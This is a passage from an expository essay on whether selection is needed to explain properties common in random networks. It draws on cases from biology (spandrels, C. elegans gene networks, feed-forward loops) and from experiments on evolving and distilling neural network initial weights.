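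Selection may also be needed to preserve a property that arose by chance. Suppose that in each generation, 3 in 1,000 of the lineages with a property lose it, and 1 in 1,000 of those without it gain it. Without selection, the share that has the property settles at a quarter, whatever it was at the start. If every lineage has it at first, the share falls halfway to a quarter in about 173 generations. So if all members of an old species have a property like this, something must be maintaining it, even though finding it took only two bits. This objection is weaker when nearly all random networks have the property, because mutation then seldom removes it.

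*Are There Laws of Genome Evolution?* (Koonin, 2011) discusses a test in laboratory lines of the roundworm *C. elegans* that biologists bred almost without selection, so that mutations could accumulate. Researchers built one network from these lines and another from wild worms by linking genes whose activity rose and fell together. The overall architecture of the two networks was indistinguishable. Koonin concludes that selection does not maintain this architecture, and that useful properties such as robustness may come "for free".

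That is reasonable for the overall architecture, at least over the length of the experiment. But the lines started from evolved worms, so they can't show how the architecture first arose. Koonin also argues that selection has little effect on the positions of individual genes in the network, because a gene's position in one network did not predict its position in the other. This doesn't follow, because the positions would also fail to match if selection held genes in place in the wild and mutation moved them in the laboratory. A reviewer, Ruben Valas, pointed to the original researchers' own warning that similar overall patterns can hide important differences in detail.

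### Spandrels

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) takes its main example of a by-product from St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. Putting a dome on four rounded arches leaves a tapering triangular space, called a spandrel, between each pair of neighbouring arches. Artists decorated the four spandrels with mosaics that fit so well that one might mistakenly think the architect built the arches to make room for them. Once the arches are specified, the spandrels take no extra bits to specify, although the mosaics do.

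Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists often confuse a feature's present use with the reason it exists. *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny front legs for something, but they may have shrunk as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged its head and hind legs. Gould and Lewontin agreed that natural selection is the most important cause of evolution, but they complained that when one story about a feature's benefits failed, biologists usually replaced it with another instead of testing a different kind of explanation.

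In one of Gould and Lewontin's examples, the biologist Barash put a stuffed male near bluebird nests, once before the female laid eggs and twice afterwards. The resident male became less aggressive each time. Barash argued that a rival no longer threatens the male's paternity once the eggs are there. But the male may simply have recognised the same stuffed bird. They suggested an obvious control, showing the stuffed bird to a male for the first time after the eggs are laid.

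They also describe a possible sign that selection has taken over a by-product. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher studied a pattern of diverging lines on the shells of many molluscs. The pattern usually seems to have no function, and some of the clams that have it live buried in mud, where nothing can see it. In one species, it serves as camouflage and varies much less from one animal to the next.

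Queller (1995) called the spandrels paper a polemic and thought that other biologists had already answered it effectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* sets out the usual answer. Any model of the best possible trait already includes limits on what the organism could be like, and selection explains why the organism has one of the remaining options rather than another. Over long periods, new mutations may also remove those limits. Some adaptationists add that the main thing for evolutionary biology to explain is the apparent design of organisms, so a feature that arises without selection was never the main problem.

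This answer works better for strict limits than for biases. The two-input unit cannot compute AND, so selection can only choose among the remaining functions. Simplicity bias often leaves nearly every function possible but makes some more likely than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a bias counts as a cause if a cause is anything that makes an outcome more probable. In Schaper and Louis's simulations, a common RNA structure usually took over even when a rare one was much fitter, so a model with selection alone would have predicted that the wrong structure would take over.

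The same article describes three claims that the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished: that selection played some role in a trait's evolution, that it was an important cause, and that it was enough to explain the trait by itself. For molecular traits, such as DNA sequences, the article adds a fourth possibility, that selection played no role. Finding that a property is common in random networks counts against the claim that selection was enough and may weaken the claim that it was important, but it does not establish that selection played no role. To test whether selection was enough, Orzack and Sober compare a model that contains only selection with one that adds chance and constraints, and they require the predictions to match the data quantitatively, as well as in general direction.

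### Selection of the starting point

The random ensemble may itself be a product of selection. Engineers arrived at ReLU units and normalisation partly by trial and error, and these choices help keep random networks simple. Choosing the best of 11 designs, as Saxe and colleagues did, can supply up to 3.5 bits of information. That is a small amount, but every network later drawn from the chosen design benefits from it.

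Evolution can do the same with the rules by which a brain wires itself. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compare the information in genomes and brains. The genome of *C. elegans* can hold up to about 200 million bits, and a full table of the connections among the worm's 302 neurons takes only about 90,000. In humans, the genome holds about 10⁹ bits, but the wiring of the cortex would take at least 10¹⁵. Because of this mismatch, the "genomic bottleneck", our genome can't specify each connection separately and has to encode rules that each apply to many connections.

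To test how much ability such rules can carry, Shuvaev and colleagues used two artificial networks. The large one, with about 600,000 weights, classified MNIST digits. The small one, with about 2,000 weights, represented the genome. It took the labels of two units in the large network as input and output the strength of the connection between them. In each round, they trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used the small network's output as the large network's initial weights for the next round.

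The large network eventually got 94% of new digits right before further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. With a genome less than a third as big, it got 79%. On CIFAR-10, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% before training, compared with 89% after full training.

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights that the small network had produced, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. The original accuracy therefore depended on how the weights were arranged, and hardly any random arrangement would match it. But the shuffled network still learned much faster than an ordinary random one. It was in effect a random draw from a better distribution of weights, so that distribution alone preserved some of the benefit of selection.

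This was not a realistic model of evolution, because gradient descent improved both networks and the genome copied what the large network had learned, which genes can't do. The head start was also specific to the task. On pictures of clothing, a network that started from the digit genome learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to connect the modules of a reservoir. In one task, each module tracked the parity of a different number of recent bits, from 2 to 40. With 80 units per module, training the links between modules directly means adjusting 243,200 weights, whereas a small genome network needed orders of magnitude fewer. When the modules were small, the genome network's connections also withstood random disturbances better than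 directly trained ones. However, the disturbances had the same absolute size in both cases, so larger weights could explain some of that advantage.

A case described in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) is closer to a true random ensemble. Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) evolved only the probabilities of connections between different types of neuron. The resulting networks could carry out simple computations and control movements without learning. Anyone who sampled these networks would find such abilities common and might wrongly conclude that selection was not needed. *Double-Scoring* (2026) proposes using this approach in machine learning, with an evolutionary search for distributions from which to draw initial weights. It suggests that evolution may have achieved similar results this way, for example in hoofed animals, which move about soon after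 birth.

Selection can also shape a network's starting weights in ways that a test of its abilities before training would miss. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, scored each network in a population after a short period of training, but passed on the weights it had before training. On a pole-balancing task, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 time steps out of 1,000 before training, no better than ordinary untrained networks. On a second task, learning the attributes of plants and animals, an ordinary network needed 1,597 rounds of training, while one that had evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

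Selection may not explain all of the faster learning, though. The initial weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added random changes of about 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, these changes would typically add up to about 0.6 even without selection, and larger weights alone may speed up learning. A comparison with networks that went through the same mutations but had randomly chosen parents would show how much of the gain came from selection.

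Some arguments from random networks hold even if selection shaped the ensemble. If the property is also common in unselected ensembles, selection of the ensemble isn't needed to explain it. If selection shaped the wiring rules for another purpose, the property may still be a by-product. Because a human genome could specify at most about a millionth of the information in the cortex's wiring, most of the wiring's detail must come from general rules, chance and learning.

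### Telling the explanations apart

One test is to change the ensemble and see whether the property remains. Puente, Terrero-Escalante and Radillo-Ochoa (2025), in *Rules, agents and order*, added links one at a time to networks of 500 nodes that carry a resource from sources to sinks. In one version they kept every random link, and in another only those that increased the amount reaching the sinks. They also tried preferential attachment, in which nodes with many links are more likely to get new ones, without selecting for transport. They then looked for dense cores, such as a 3-core, a group in which every node has at least three links to others in the group. The table shows the networks' average number of links per node when each core appeared.

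| How the network grew | 3-core | 4-core | 5-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every random link kept | 3.29 | 5.09 | 6.71 |
| Only links that improve transport kept | 2.46 | 4.32 | 6.38 |
| Preferential attachment, no selection | 2.64 | 4.35 | 6.04 |

Early cores are weak evidence of selection unless we know how the network grew. They look like a sign of selection when compared with the first row alone, but preferential attachment produced the 3-core and 4-core almost as early, and the 5-core even earlier.

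Another test is to rerun evolution from the start without selection. Xiong and colleagues did this for the feed-forward loop (A regulates B and C, and B regulates C) with only activating links. If C turns on only when both A and B are active, the loop filters out brief signals, because A's signal has ended by the time B becomes active. In the simulations, selection for filtering out brief signals often produced such loops. They were much rarer in each of three controls: no selection, selection without brief signals, and selection with harmless brief signals.

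The second and third controls separate the effects of selection for this function from those of selection in general. Some loops appeared in the controls, but C usually didn't need both inputs, and most of these loops depended on weak binding sites. So the wiring pattern arises easily without selection for this function, but a working filter usually needs that selection.

*Selection Shapes Transcriptional Logic and Regulatory Specialization in Genetic Networks* reports a similar split between features that require selection and features that don't. In its simulations, a transcription factor's effect on a given gene was clearly positive or clearly negative only in networks that had evolved to perform a function. Most factors also came to specialise in either activating or repressing genes, but this happened even without selection, as long as genes could duplicate.

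Evidence from real cells is harder to interpret because nobody can rerun their evolution. *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?* points out that even if selection maintains every link in a bacterium's gene network, this doesn't show that it favoured each small circuit as a unit. Widder, Solé and Macía (2012), in *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks*, offer another explanation for why some types of feed-forward loop are more common than others. They calculated how likely each type is to perform each possible function, and found that the shape of this probability distribution correlates well with how common the type is in nature.

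The last test is to compare how much of a property the random ensemble has with how much selection adds. Dehghani (2026), in *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, evolved reservoirs to predict a chaotic system of waves. Each generation had 300 reservoirs with random connections. The search could change only five general settings, such as the number of units and connections per unit.

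| Measure | First generation | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error score | about 0.1 | about 0.01 |
| Average connection cost | about 68 | about 29 |
| Centre of the spectrum, a summary of the wiring pattern | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| Average modularity | about 0 | about 0 |

Selection accounts for most of the accuracy, since it cut the error about tenfold. The wiring pattern hardly changed, so the random ensemble already had it. None of the five settings controls how connections form groups, so modularity would probably have stayed near zero even without selection. This is a simpler explanation than Dehghani's suggestion that selection held modularity at its starting level.

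It is harder to say why the connection cost fell. The search selected for accurate prediction, not sparse wiring, and connection cost had almost no correlation with error across the population (−0.07). The drop could be a by-product of settings that improved prediction in some other way, or it could be due to chance in which reservoirs survived early on. Repeating the search with randomly chosen survivors would show how far the cost falls without selection.
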